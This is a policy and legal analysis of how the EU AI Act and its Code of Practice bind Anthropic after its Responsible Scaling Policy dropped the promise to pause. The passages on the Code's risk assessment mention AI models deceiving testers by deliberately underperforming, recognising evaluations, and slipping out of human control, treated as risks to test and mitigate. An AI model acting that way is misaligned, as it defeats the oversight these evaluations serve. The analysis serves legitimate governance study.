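# The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI as a Constraint on Anthropic's Scaling

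## Anthropic's scaling policy and the European rules

Anthropic is an AI company in San Francisco that develops the Claude models. Since September 2023 it has published a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary statement of how it will handle catastrophic risks from those models. "Scaling" means making models more capable by training them with more computing power and data. The European Union regulates the same models through its AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which places legal duties on the makers of the most capable models. Anthropic has signed the Code of Practice of July 2025, which sets out in practical detail how a company can meet those duties.

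Both the policy and the law address what should happen when a model becomes too dangerous for its safeguards. Anthropic had publicly promised to hold such a model back, but it withdrew that promise in February 2026. The European duties are now in force, and more depends on them than if the promise had stood.

### Thresholds, safeguards and the promise to pause

Anthropic presented its first RSP, of 19 September 2023, as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that would keep the risk acceptable. The policy's workings are clearest in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on 14 May 2025 and was the last version before a complete rewrite. It defined in advance Capability Thresholds, the levels of ability at which Anthropic's existing protections would no longer be enough, and the Required Safeguards that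 a model at each level had to have. These safeguards came in numbered packages called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Each package combined deployment safeguards against misuse by the model's users with security safeguards against theft of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, with which a thief could run a copy).

A model reached the weapons threshold if it could significantly help someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic then had to apply both parts of ASL-3: safeguards that withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and strong protection against theft by non-state attackers. If a model could dramatically speed up AI development, Anthropic needed at least ASL-4 security, which had to be good enough to stop theft by state-level attackers.

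Anthropic planned a full assessment whenever a model was notably more capable than the last one it had fully assessed, which meant a fourfold increase in effective compute (training computation, adjusted for better methods) or six months of accumulated refinements. If the company could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed it, upgrade the safeguards and check that they met the standard before deploying.

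The design assumes that capabilities may advance faster than protections. An *unmet safeguard* is a protection that a company's own rules, or the Code, call for at a given capability level but that the company does not yet have in place. Under the original RSP, an unmet safeguard was a reason to stop. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, interpret this as a commitment to pause both development and release if Anthropic could not have adequate protections ready before the next capability level.

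The promise was softer in its details. Under version 2.2, if Anthropic could not put ASL-3 safeguards in place at once, it undertook to bring the risk down to acceptable levels until it could, so it might use interim measures instead of halting. It had not yet defined ASL-4 and planned to do so in a later update. The policy also had a footnote that Williams and Freund call an escape clause. In 2023 the footnote covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor on the way to causing a global catastrophe. From the second version on, it allowed Anthropic to lower its own safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. Every commitment was therefore conditional in principle, although many people took the promise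 as binding and, according to Williams and Freund, Anthropic failed to correct them.

### What version 3.0 removed

Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic dropped the language about not training or deploying without adequate safeguards, and it stopped specifying ASL packages for future capability levels. Instead, it separated what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Security against theft by state-level attackers, previously required, became a recommendation. Anthropic also dropped an earlier threshold for AI research, which was a model that could do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. It therefore no longer had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks of such a model pursuing its own goals.

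Anthropic kept its existing protections, including its commitment to at least ASL-3 measures for models that could help with chemical or biological weapons. It also added two kinds of reporting. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, gives an overall judgement of how dangerous Anthropic's models are and explains why the company is going ahead. The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of goals that Anthropic does not treat as hard commitments.

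The main reason Anthropic gave was a collective action problem: all parties would be better off if everyone showed restraint, but any party that does so alone loses out. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still gives this explanation. If one company paused to build protections while others pressed on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund also report that the old rules gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave his personal views in the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He expected the move away from hard commitments to upset some readers. He pointed out that Anthropic had always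 been able to revise the policy, though it had been easy to get the impression that the company was binding itself.

The collective action argument is a reasonable one against promising to stop alone. Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise in anticipation. But the argument is no reason to resist a rule that binds every developer at once. Anthropic agrees, and thinks the best arrangement is probably one in which third parties decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems, and whether the arguments are good enough. Williams and Freund argue that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic ought to be pushing for it harder than it does. The AI Act is one of the few existing attempts at such regulation.

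How much the February 2026 rewrite weakened Anthropic's policy depends on how much the promise to pause had been worth. Williams and Freund had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and on balance they preferred an open admission to a commitment the company would not keep. But they thought the promise made it riskier for Anthropic's reputation to release a model without adequate protections, because such a release would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. They do not expect the same reaction to a report that calls the risk unacceptably high and then justifies the release anyway. If they are right, the rewrite mainly removed a reputational deterrent, and any legal deterrent would have to replace it.

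Anthropic has amended the policy four times since. In version 3.1, in April 2026, it stated explicitly that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks fit, but did not commit to doing so. None of the amendments restored the general promise, though a few commitments to delay survive, all of them dependent on what competitors are doing. Version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026, was still the current version when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December 2026.

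The new layout of Anthropic's scaling policy makes unmet safeguards easier to spot. Version 3.4 has a table of thresholds, with Anthropic's own plans in one column and its recommendations for the industry in the next. Anthropic describes the table as a map from capabilities to the protections it believes they call for. Where a recommendation is stronger than the plan, Anthropic is therefore naming a protection that it thinks a model needs but has not committed to provide. If that protection is missing, it still counts as an unmet safeguard, but its absence no longer breaches Anthropic's own policy.

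### The European rules and the models they single out

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into their products. Every provider of such a model has documentation and copyright duties. The Act adds heavier duties for a much smaller group, general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Systemic risk means a risk of large-scale harm specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, such as help with biological weapons or the loss of human control over an AI system.

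A model falls into this group if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. Because that is hard to measure, the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps by a computer) has such capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold.

Claude's scale and standing make it safe to infer that it belongs in the Act's systemic-risk category. The largest training runs had reached about 10^25 operations by 2023, and leading developers have gone well beyond that since. Anthropic builds its models to compete at the frontier, which is the Act's underlying test. The company also emphasized the assessment of catastrophic risks when it explained why it would sign the Code, and that duty applies only to models in this category.

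The Code adds detail to the Act's broad duties. Independent experts prepared it with input from many interested parties, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), and it appeared on 10 July 2025. It has three separately authored chapters: Transparency, Copyright, and Safety and Security. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a working group chair, helped draft the Safety and Security chapter, which is relevant only to the few companies whose models carry systemic risk. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance with the Act. Signing is voluntary, but the Act binds companies whether or not they sign.

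Anthropic announced in July 2025 that it intended to sign the Code. It argued that the Code advances transparency, safety and accountability, and that such flexible standards would let Europe adopt AI widely without giving up on safety. It also claimed that the safety frameworks the Code requires "build upon Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Policy". The version of that policy in force that month, 2.2, still included the promise to pause.

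The announcement put almost as much weight on flexibility. Anthropic cited its most recent change to the RSP as an example of healthy revision, and described it as clarifying which attackers its ASL-3 security had to keep out. According to the policy's version history, the change excluded sophisticated insiders from the standard, which had previously excluded only a narrower class of insiders working for states. Anthropic judged that the threats in question did not warrant protection against sophisticated insiders, but the example shows that the flexibility it valued included room to narrow a requirement.

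The European Commission lists Anthropic as a signatory of the Code, along with Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Mistral AI and 15 others. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta is not on the list. The AI Act's own duties also apply to developers that have not signed, which matters more than the number of signatories to a company that fears being the only one to hold back.

Anthropic handles its legal duties in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025. Anthropic explains that this framework addresses SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and other regulatory requirements, while the RSP remains its voluntary policy. The compliance framework is wider in some respects, covering cyberattacks, radiological and nuclear threats, and harmful manipulation, none of which has a threshold in the current RSP. Because of this separation, Anthropic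 could release itself from a voluntary commitment by rewriting the RSP in February 2026, but not from its obligations under European law.

The two histories overlap as follows.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic issues the first RSP, with the promise to pause |
| 10 July 2025 | The Code appears; Anthropic announces later that month that it will sign |
| 2 August 2025 | The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin to apply |
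| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic drops the promise in version 3.0 of the RSP |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission gains its powers to enforce those duties, including by fines |

Anthropic's duties applied for a year before the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, could enforce them. For models on the European market before 2 August 2025, providers have until August 2027 to comply.

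### The question in exact form

An unmet safeguard is now a real possibility. In a 10 November 2026 amendment to its filing for a public share offering, Anthropic stated that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. Under the policy, this can happen in two ways: a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or the company could "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of AI progress that plausibly owes much to automation. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that the determination rests on expectation, since Anthropic based it on its overall rate of progress and on future models, without identifying them or giving a date. One day earlier, in the technical report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had judged that this model did not meet the threshold, and called the judgement uncertain.

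At that threshold, Anthropic recommends that any developer be able to argue strongly that even a team backed by a leading state could not cause a catastrophe by using or stealing its models. It expects this to require security at roughly the fourth level of a scale devised by the research institute RAND. Anthropic itself commits to ambitious security research, detailed logging of its own AI development and systematic tests of Claude's behaviour, with outside review of its reports on this work. It does not commit to reaching the fourth level before it proceeds.

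Automated research also shows why "going on" is too coarse a description. A model can speed up the development of its successors inside the company before any customer has used it. Anthropic might continue to train such a model, use it internally to write code and run experiments, or sell access to it, in Europe or only elsewhere. Many of the Act's duties apply to placing a model on the market, which means first making it available in the EU, so a rule that restricts sales could leave training and internal use unaffected.

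If a Claude model reaches a level that calls for a safeguard Anthropic does not have, Anthropic can continue without the safeguard or stop until it has one. The question is whether European law makes Anthropic stand to lose more by continuing than by stopping, considered separately for training, internal use and sale. The losses from continuing are the penalties, restrictions and other harms to Anthropic that it could expect from European law, allowing for the chance that the AI Office never acts. The losses from stopping are the revenue Anthropic would give up and the ground it would lose to competitors, which it regards as bad for safety as well as for business.

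## What signing adds to duties the law already imposes

The AI Act binds Anthropic whether or not it signs the Code. Signing can therefore make a pause more likely only by making the Act's duties easier to enforce or by changing how closely the AI Office watches the company.

### Who can enforce what

Four kinds of rule could apply to a Claude model with an unmet safeguard, but only a duty in the Act itself has the force of law.

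| Kind of rule | Example | Who can change it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty in the AI Act | Mitigate systemic risks | The EU's legislators | The Commission, acting through the AI Office, with fines since 2 August 2026 |
| Commitment in the Code | Write a Framework and follow it | The AI Office can propose changes, but each signatory decides whether to sign them | Nobody directly; the Commission monitors adherence and can act on a breach of the Act |
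| Rule in the company's Framework | A safeguard for models at a given risk tier | The company, which must explain the change to the AI Office | Nobody directly; a departure from the rule is also a departure from the Code |
| Public promise | A pledge in the RSP | The company | Nobody under the AI Act; critics, staff and customers can object |

Suppose Anthropic's Framework required security against state-backed thieves once a model could automate AI research, and a Claude model reached that level before the security was ready. If Anthropic had also promised in its RSP to wait, breaking that promise would have no consequence under the AI Act. Releasing the model would break the Framework's rule and also depart from the Code. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), the text of the Safety and Security chapter, commits signatories to carrying out their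 own Frameworks. But the Commission could fine Anthropic for the release only by showing a breach of the Act, in this case that the model's security was inadequate or that Anthropic had failed to mitigate the risks.

Anthropic writes both its RSP and its Framework, so it has some say over which of its plans acquire legal weight. It can keep an ambitious goal in the RSP, where only its reputation is at stake. But the Code requires the Framework to outline the mitigations Anthropic would need at each systemic risk tier. These tiers are measurable levels that Anthropic defines and uses to judge whether a risk is acceptable.

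### What Article 55 requires with or without a signature

The four safety duties are in Article 55(1) of the AI Act. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but left these duties alone, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the text, makes easy to check. The provider of a model with systemic risk must:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model behave dangerously);
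- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them promptly to the AI Office, with possible remedies;
- give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate protection against cyberattack.

A missing safeguard could breach Article 55's duty to mitigate risks or its duty to provide cybersecurity, but both are broadly worded. The article does not specify how far a provider must reduce a risk or which attackers it must keep out, and it does not expressly order anyone to stop. The AI Office would have to argue from words such as "mitigate" and "adequate" that the lack of a particular safeguard put Anthropic in breach.

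Some supporting duties also apply without a signature. A provider must cooperate with the Commission and notify it within two weeks after a model passes the computing threshold or the provider learns that it will. A company based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it places a model on the market. The representative must verify that the company has met its Article 55 duties. If the representative has reason to think the company is breaking the Act, it must give up the role and immediately tell the AI Office why. The AI Office could therefore learn of a breach even if Anthropic had never signed the Code, although a representative presumably depends on the company for most of what it knows.

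### Why signatories do not enjoy a presumption of conformity

Article 55(2) allows a provider to rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance with these duties until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a technical specification that a European standards body draws up at the Commission's request. A provider that uses neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses.

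Under Article 56, the AI Office encourages and helps with the drafting of codes of practice, and a public body must then judge whether each code covers the Act's duties. The Commission and the AI Board endorsed the current Code on 1 August 2025, according to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force*.

According to some accounts, signatories gain more than this. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, described a "presumption of conformity" as a strong incentive to sign, because regulators would assume that a company adhering to the Code complied with the Act. Under such a presumption, Anthropic could point to its adherence in a dispute over an unmet safeguard, and the Commission would have to prove that the company had nevertheless fallen short.

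The Act grants this presumption only to companies that comply with harmonised standards, and only as far as the standards cover the duties. For codes, Article 55(2) has the weaker phrase "may rely". In the Code's opening objectives, Samwald and colleagues add that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". That alone would not settle the matter, since a presumption that the regulator can rebut is not conclusive either. But when the European Union amended the Act in July 2026, its legislators explained in recital 41 that codes have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". A recital explains a law and does not itself bind anyone, but this one agrees with the wording of Article 55(2). (It cites Article 54(2) by mistake. That provision concerns authorised representatives and has nothing to do with codes.)

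The same amendment removed the Commission's power to give the Code more force by approving it through an implementing act, a binding executive measure. Approval would have given the Code "general validity" throughout the EU, and CSET had expected the Commission to grant it. Under the current Article 56, the Commission only assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result. Article 55(2) still refers to an "approved" code, which looks like a leftover. According to recital 41, providers should be able to rely on any code that has passed the adequacy assessment.

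The Commission's stated practice comes close to a presumption, so the mistake about one is understandable. In a set of answers about signing, the European Commission (2025) commits to focusing its enforcement on whether signatories adhere to the Code. Paul, Weiss (2025), a law firm, understood the AI Office to be offering to treat signatories that follow the Code as complying with the Act, and asked whether this amounted to a safe harbour. But the Commission can change its enforcement practice without changing the law, and a court need not follow that practice. The Commission acknowledges, in its answers about its guidelines, that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

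### Does the signature change much?

There is a good argument that signing adds nothing to Anthropic's legal duties. Article 55 binds Anthropic whether or not it signs, and the Code is voluntary. In its general questions and answers, last updated on 20 July 2026, the European Commission says that the Code "does not impose obligations" or extend existing ones. The AI Office expects even companies that refuse to sign to explain how their own measures meet the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code's.

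These premises are correct, but they do not show that signing has no effect. If the Code only spells out how to meet the Act's existing duties, a signatory that drops one of the Code's measures can no longer cite its adherence to the Code as evidence of compliance. This would not automatically breach the Act, because following the Code is sufficient for compliance but not necessary. Anthropic would, however, have to show that what it did instead was adequate.

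The law firm Paul, Weiss warns that companies signing the Code may be publicly committing to measures that go beyond the Act. If a measure does go further, a company could break it and still comply with the law. This uncertainty matters most for the Code's commitment not to proceed while a risk is unacceptable, because Article 55 does not explicitly state such a rule.

Signing arguably adds a great deal because the statute is vague. CSET points out that it is unclear what a duty to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks means in practice. The Code turns this duty into steps that an official can check. A signatory must confirm its Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. It must give the AI Office unredacted access within five business days. Every update needs a version number, a date and an explanation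 of what changed and why.

At least once a year after a model goes on the market, the signatory must also assess whether its Framework is still adequate and whether it has followed the Framework. It must do so sooner if it has reason to believe that the Framework's adequacy or its own adherence is in serious doubt, for example after an incident or a near miss, or because a safeguard is becoming less effective. The assessment must cover any departures from the Framework and the reasons for them. If more departures are likely, the signatory must make a remediation plan.

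If Anthropic signed and then went ahead without a safeguard its Framework required, it would have to record that decision and the reasons for it. This record is probably the most valuable thing that signing adds when a safeguard is unmet, because the AI Office could start from Anthropic's own view that the model needed the safeguard. Under Article 55 alone, officials would first have to establish that need themselves, against a company that knows far more about the model than they do.

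The Code is easier to check on procedure than on substance. An official can readily see that a company has missed a deadline, but will find it much harder to prove that the company set a risk tier too high. Paul, Weiss noted that the drafters had removed much of the detail about what a Framework should contain and put more weight on general principles. The Code's provision on notifying the AI Office mentions only the Framework and its updates, so the Office may have to use its power to request information to get the self-assessment that lists the departures.

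The drafters tried to stop companies from exploiting the loose wording. Signatories accept that the measures should be interpreted in light of their purpose of assessing and mitigating systemic risks, and in line with any guidance from the AI Office. They also recognise that appropriate measures will often have to match at least the state of the art. These terms would make it harder for Anthropic to defend a Framework that had all the required headings but failed to address a known danger.

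Signing may also reduce scrutiny. The Commission promises signatories "increased trust" and warns that companies that don't sign may receive more requests for information and for access to test their models. A signatory therefore gives the AI Office better documents but may face fewer questions about them. Signing probably makes it riskier for a company with a demanding Framework to leave a safeguard unmet, but it might put a company with a weak Framework under less pressure than if it had not signed.

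### What Meta and xAI must show instead

Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the Code (Khayat, 2025, *AI Act a look back at the controversial publication*). It has the same duties as Anthropic under Article 55 for any model with systemic risk that it places on the EU market, but it has to show in its own way that it meets them.

A company that has not signed the Code shows compliance by telling the AI Office which measures it has taken and explaining why they are sufficient. The European Commission suggests a gap analysis that compares those measures with the ones in the Code. Its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* directs companies that have not signed to report how they intend to comply, through the same secure platform that signatories use for their Frameworks. Because the AI Office will know less about such a company, it may ask for information and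 access throughout a model's life, including about later modifications. The law firm Paul, Weiss summed up the position as "The Code is King" in its *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*.

Meta, which refused to sign the Code, has more freedom than Anthropic to design its own approach. It has not committed to writing a Framework with risk tiers, so it does not have to record in advance which safeguards its future models will require. If Meta released a model with weak protections, the AI Office could still bring a case, but it might have to define the missing safeguard itself. The law therefore only partly addresses Anthropic's fear of being the only company to hold back. It binds Anthropic's competitors too, but a signatory may give the regulator better evidence against itself than a non-signatory would.

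xAI, with its signature on the Safety and Security chapter alone, is in the same position as Anthropic on systemic risk. It has the same commitments and the same right to rely on the Code. On transparency and copyright it has to demonstrate compliance by other adequate means, as Meta does. A company that opts out of a chapter loses the Code's benefits for the duties in that chapter alone, so xAI's partial signature makes no difference to what it must do about an unmet safeguard.

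### Withdrawing from the Code, or rewriting the Framework

The European Commission confirms that a signatory may withdraw at any time. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, but it cannot impose a stricter version on existing signatories and can only invite them to sign a new one. In the meantime, it can issue guidance on what the existing text means.

Withdrawal would free Anthropic from the Code's commitments, including the one to follow its own Framework. The Article 55 duties would remain, and Anthropic would have to defend its measures in the same way as Meta. It would still be answerable for any earlier breach of the Act. If Anthropic left to release a model without a safeguard its Framework required, it would have to argue that the model was adequately protected anyway. The AI Office would already have seen the Framework, in which Anthropic had said the safeguard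 was necessary.

Eight companies have disappeared from the European Commission's list of signatories without any public explanation, so it is unclear whether they withdrew or left the list for some other reason. An earlier version had 28 names, not counting xAI, and the current one has 21, including one new name. None of the eight is a leading AI developer, and a departure by Anthropic would almost certainly draw more attention.

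Anthropic could more easily avoid a constraint by rewriting its Framework while remaining a signatory. The Code lets a signatory update its Framework and decide for itself when the new version is final. CSET therefore overstates the Code's requirements when it argues that companies cannot adjust their risk tolerance just before a release because they must define acceptable risk in advance. The Framework must still stay at least state of the art, and the signatory must send each new version to the AI Office with an explanation.

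Weakening the Framework is still harder than changing a voluntary policy. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, it explained its reasons to the public but did not have to satisfy a regulator. If it weakened a safeguard in its Framework, it would have to explain the change to the EU's AI Office, which can question its reasons, and the Commission could fine the company if its protections no longer met Article 55. The Commission also considers a company's commitments under the Code when it sets a fine.

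### The first year's leniency has ended

In its general answers, the European Commission promised that during the year from 2 August 2025 the AI Office would not treat signatories as having broken their commitments merely because they had not fully implemented them straight after signing. The Office would assume good faith and "not reproach them for violating the AI Act". The Commission was more cautious in its answers about signing, where it said the AI Office would "not necessarily" find that such a company had broken its commitments. It gave the Code's cybersecurity measures as an example of something that could take time.

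One stated aim of this cooperation was to let companies keep placing models on the EU market without delay. A signatory whose security measures were unfinished in that first year could therefore expect help completing them and had little reason to fear an order to hold the model back.

The concession gave signatories little more than an assurance that the AI Office would not hold early gaps in compliance against them. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the Commission could not formally request information, demand access to models or order recalls until its enforcement powers began. Until then, companies that had not signed were equally safe from fines.

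That period ended on 2 August 2026, when the Commission began to enforce the duties in full. The July amendment postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028, but not enforcement for general-purpose models. The longer grace period for models already on the European market when the duties began does not cover new Claude models.

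## The duties to assess, reduce and report risk

As a signatory, Anthropic has to take a series of steps before it offers Europe a Claude model more capable than any it already sells, and some of these steps continue for as long as the model is on sale. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* groups them into ten commitments. Anthropic already does comparable work under its RSP, so parts of the Code require little extra work. The Code adds pressure where it requires something Anthropic would not otherwise do, or where officials receive information that Anthropic withholds from the public.

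The main deadlines compare as follows.

| Step | Deadline under the Code | Nearest equivalent in RSP 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the Framework | Within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release | Publish policy changes by the day they take effect |
| Give the AI Office the Framework | Five business days after confirming it, unredacted | None, though the policy is public |
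| Complete a full risk assessment | Before release | Publish a risk analysis when releasing a significantly more capable model |
| Give the AI Office a Model Report | By the time of release | None |
| Update the Model Report | At least every six months for the most capable models | Publish a Risk Report every three to six months |
| Assess the Framework and record departures from it | At least every 12 months after release | Commission an outside review of procedure about once a year |
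| Report a serious incident | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | None |

### Which document counts as the Framework

The Framework comes first because the later steps depend on it. It must contain risk tiers, the safeguards for each tier, and trigger points at which Anthropic will run quick extra tests on a model. Anthropic might define the trigger points by elapsed time, training computation or the number of people with access. Anthropic must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached, and explain the assumptions behind the estimate. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution.

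The RSP has no equivalent of these forecasts, and they could matter a good deal if a required safeguard is not in place. If Anthropic has told the AI Office that it expects to pass a tier next spring, it cannot easily excuse late safeguards by saying that it reached the tier unexpectedly.

The Framework also has a different structure from the current RSP. In version 3.4, Anthropic explains that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" about the safeguards future models will need, so it describes the argument a developer should be able to make but does not prescribe the means. The Code allows a high-level outline of the safeguards for each tier, but a Framework that offered only a future "strong argument" would probably not comply. On this point, the Code is closer to version 2.2 of the RSP, which has thresholds and matching safeguards, than to the current version.

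The Frontier Compliance Framework is now a better candidate for Anthropic's Framework under the Code than the RSP, which looked like the obvious one when Anthropic announced in July 2025 that it would sign. In the RSP, Anthropic leaves legal requirements that go beyond the policy to separate documents, and it published the compliance framework for that purpose. The compliance framework also has the features the Code calls for, including capability tiers, an approach to mitigation, protection of model weights and a procedure for safety incidents.

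When Anthropic introduced its compliance framework in December 2025, the list of risks did not include harmful manipulation. Anthropic had added it by July 2026, so the framework now covers all four risks that the Code requires every signatory to assess. European law is a plausible reason for the addition, although Anthropic does not give one.

The identification is still an inference, because Anthropic's descriptions of the compliance framework name California's SB 53 but not the Code, and the AI Office may hold a fuller or separate European version. But a single document could serve both purposes. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, draws mainly on the Code and secondarily on SB 53.

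If Anthropic's compliance framework serves as the Framework the Code requires, the RSP does not become enforceable through the Code. Anthropic could then miss the deadline for a Risk Report, or drop a goal from its safety roadmap, without departing from the Code.

The AI Office could still use the RSP as evidence. A Framework has to be at least state of the art, which the Code defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology. If Anthropic's voluntary policy recommends a protection for a certain capability and its Framework omits it, officials can ask why. Anthropic would answer that the RSP's recommendations are deliberately ambitious and addressed to the whole industry. That is a fair reply to an accusation of breaking a promise, but it does less to show that the Framework is adequate, because the recommendations are Anthropic's own account of what would keep the risk low.

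The Framework could also rely on parts of the RSP, which Anthropic says "may serve some regulatory requirements". If the Framework refers to an RSP procedure as the way Anthropic manages a risk, Anthropic must follow that procedure to follow the Framework.

### Finding and measuring the risks

With a Framework in place, Anthropic has to work out what its new model could do. It must always consider four risks:

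- *Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm:* the model enables attacks or accidents, for instance by making such weapons much easier for malicious people to develop.
- *Loss of control:* people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- *Cyber offence:* the model enables large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- *Harmful manipulation:* the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

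Anthropic must define measurable tiers for each of these risks. It must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include the concentration of power and threats to economic security. For each risk it identifies, Anthropic develops scenarios of how the harm might occur.

The RSP lists fewer risks: chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems (ones that might pursue goals their developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The Code's duties on cyber offence and manipulation therefore go beyond the RSP.

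The RSP goes further than the Code on automated AI research by giving it a separate threshold. The Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk, not as a risk in itself. Its description of loss of control mentions models that autonomously create or improve other models, so Anthropic would have to consider automated research under that heading. But a model might greatly speed up research while people remained in control. Anthropic could then argue that no loss-of-control tier had been reached, and the AI Office would have to rely on the Code's open-ended search for other risks, such as a dangerous concentration of power.

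The Code next requires Anthropic to analyse each risk it has identified. Anthropic gathers background information, for example from expert interviews, market analysis and forecasts. It then tests the model, sets out how harm could occur, and estimates how likely and severe it would be. After release, it monitors the model for signs that the estimate was wrong.

When testing a model, Anthropic must elicit its abilities at least as skilfully as the relevant misusers could, using suitable tools, prompts and further training. It must also reduce the chance that the model deceives its testers, for instance by deliberately underperforming. The tests must be rigorous enough that their results hold outside the test environment and other researchers can reproduce them. They must include open-ended exploration as well as fixed question sets.

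The rules for the final estimate are much looser. Anthropic may express it as a percentage range multiplied by a range of damage in euros, or simply as a word such as "moderate".

Anthropic's public Risk Reports already express risk levels in words. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company raised its estimate of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" in February 2026 to "low" in August. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases this part of its case on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. The report also lists ways the case could fail, such as models recognising evaluations more often than Anthropic believes. Anthropic therefore already uses a method close to the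 risk modelling the Code requires.

A regulator could still press Anthropic on the quality of its analysis. METR (2026) reviewed the February report's argument that Anthropic's models posed very little risk from automated research, and found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on an internal survey about the use of its model. METR objected to the survey's sample size and the coarseness and framing of its questions, and discovered that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative. It also thought the argument overlooked that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it.

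METR nonetheless agreed that the risk was very low, mainly because of evidence that emerged after the model's release. The Code's standard of rigour includes adequate sample sizes, so the AI Office could have raised some of the same objections, at least if it treated the survey as part of the model's evaluation. But a regulator has little reason to delay a release because the evidence for a correct conclusion is poor.

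METR's later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July 2026 were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Competent assessors with extensive access can therefore agree on the current risk but disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. Under a Framework that ties safeguards to tiers, whether a safeguard requirement is unmet could depend on whose judgment is accepted.

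### When outsiders must test the model

In addition to running its own tests, Anthropic must have qualified outsiders evaluate a new frontier model for each systemic risk. These evaluators need expertise in the risk and in model testing, adequate information security, and, if they require access to confidential material, an agreement to protect it. To count as independent, they must not depend on Anthropic financially, operationally or through management, and they must reach their conclusions free from its control.

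One of the Code's two exceptions lets Anthropic skip outside evaluators if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already been through the process or was on the market before the Code appeared. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially raise the risk. Anthropic must also not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm, or know of any difference that would make it more dangerous. A smaller, cheaper Claude could qualify, but the company's most capable new model would have trouble meeting these conditions. The exception applies to one risk at a time, so a model might need outside evaluation for cyber offence but not for manipulation.

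The other exception applies when Anthropic looks early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still cannot appoint any. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and justify the lack of outside evaluations in its Model Report. A shortage of evaluators would therefore not automatically block a release.

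Anthropic's recent practice partly meets these requirements. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, mainly from information that Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. It also ran a few of its own tests over 10 business days. METR (2026) again had 10 business days of access for Claude Opus 5.5. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of a period long enough for most risks and methods.

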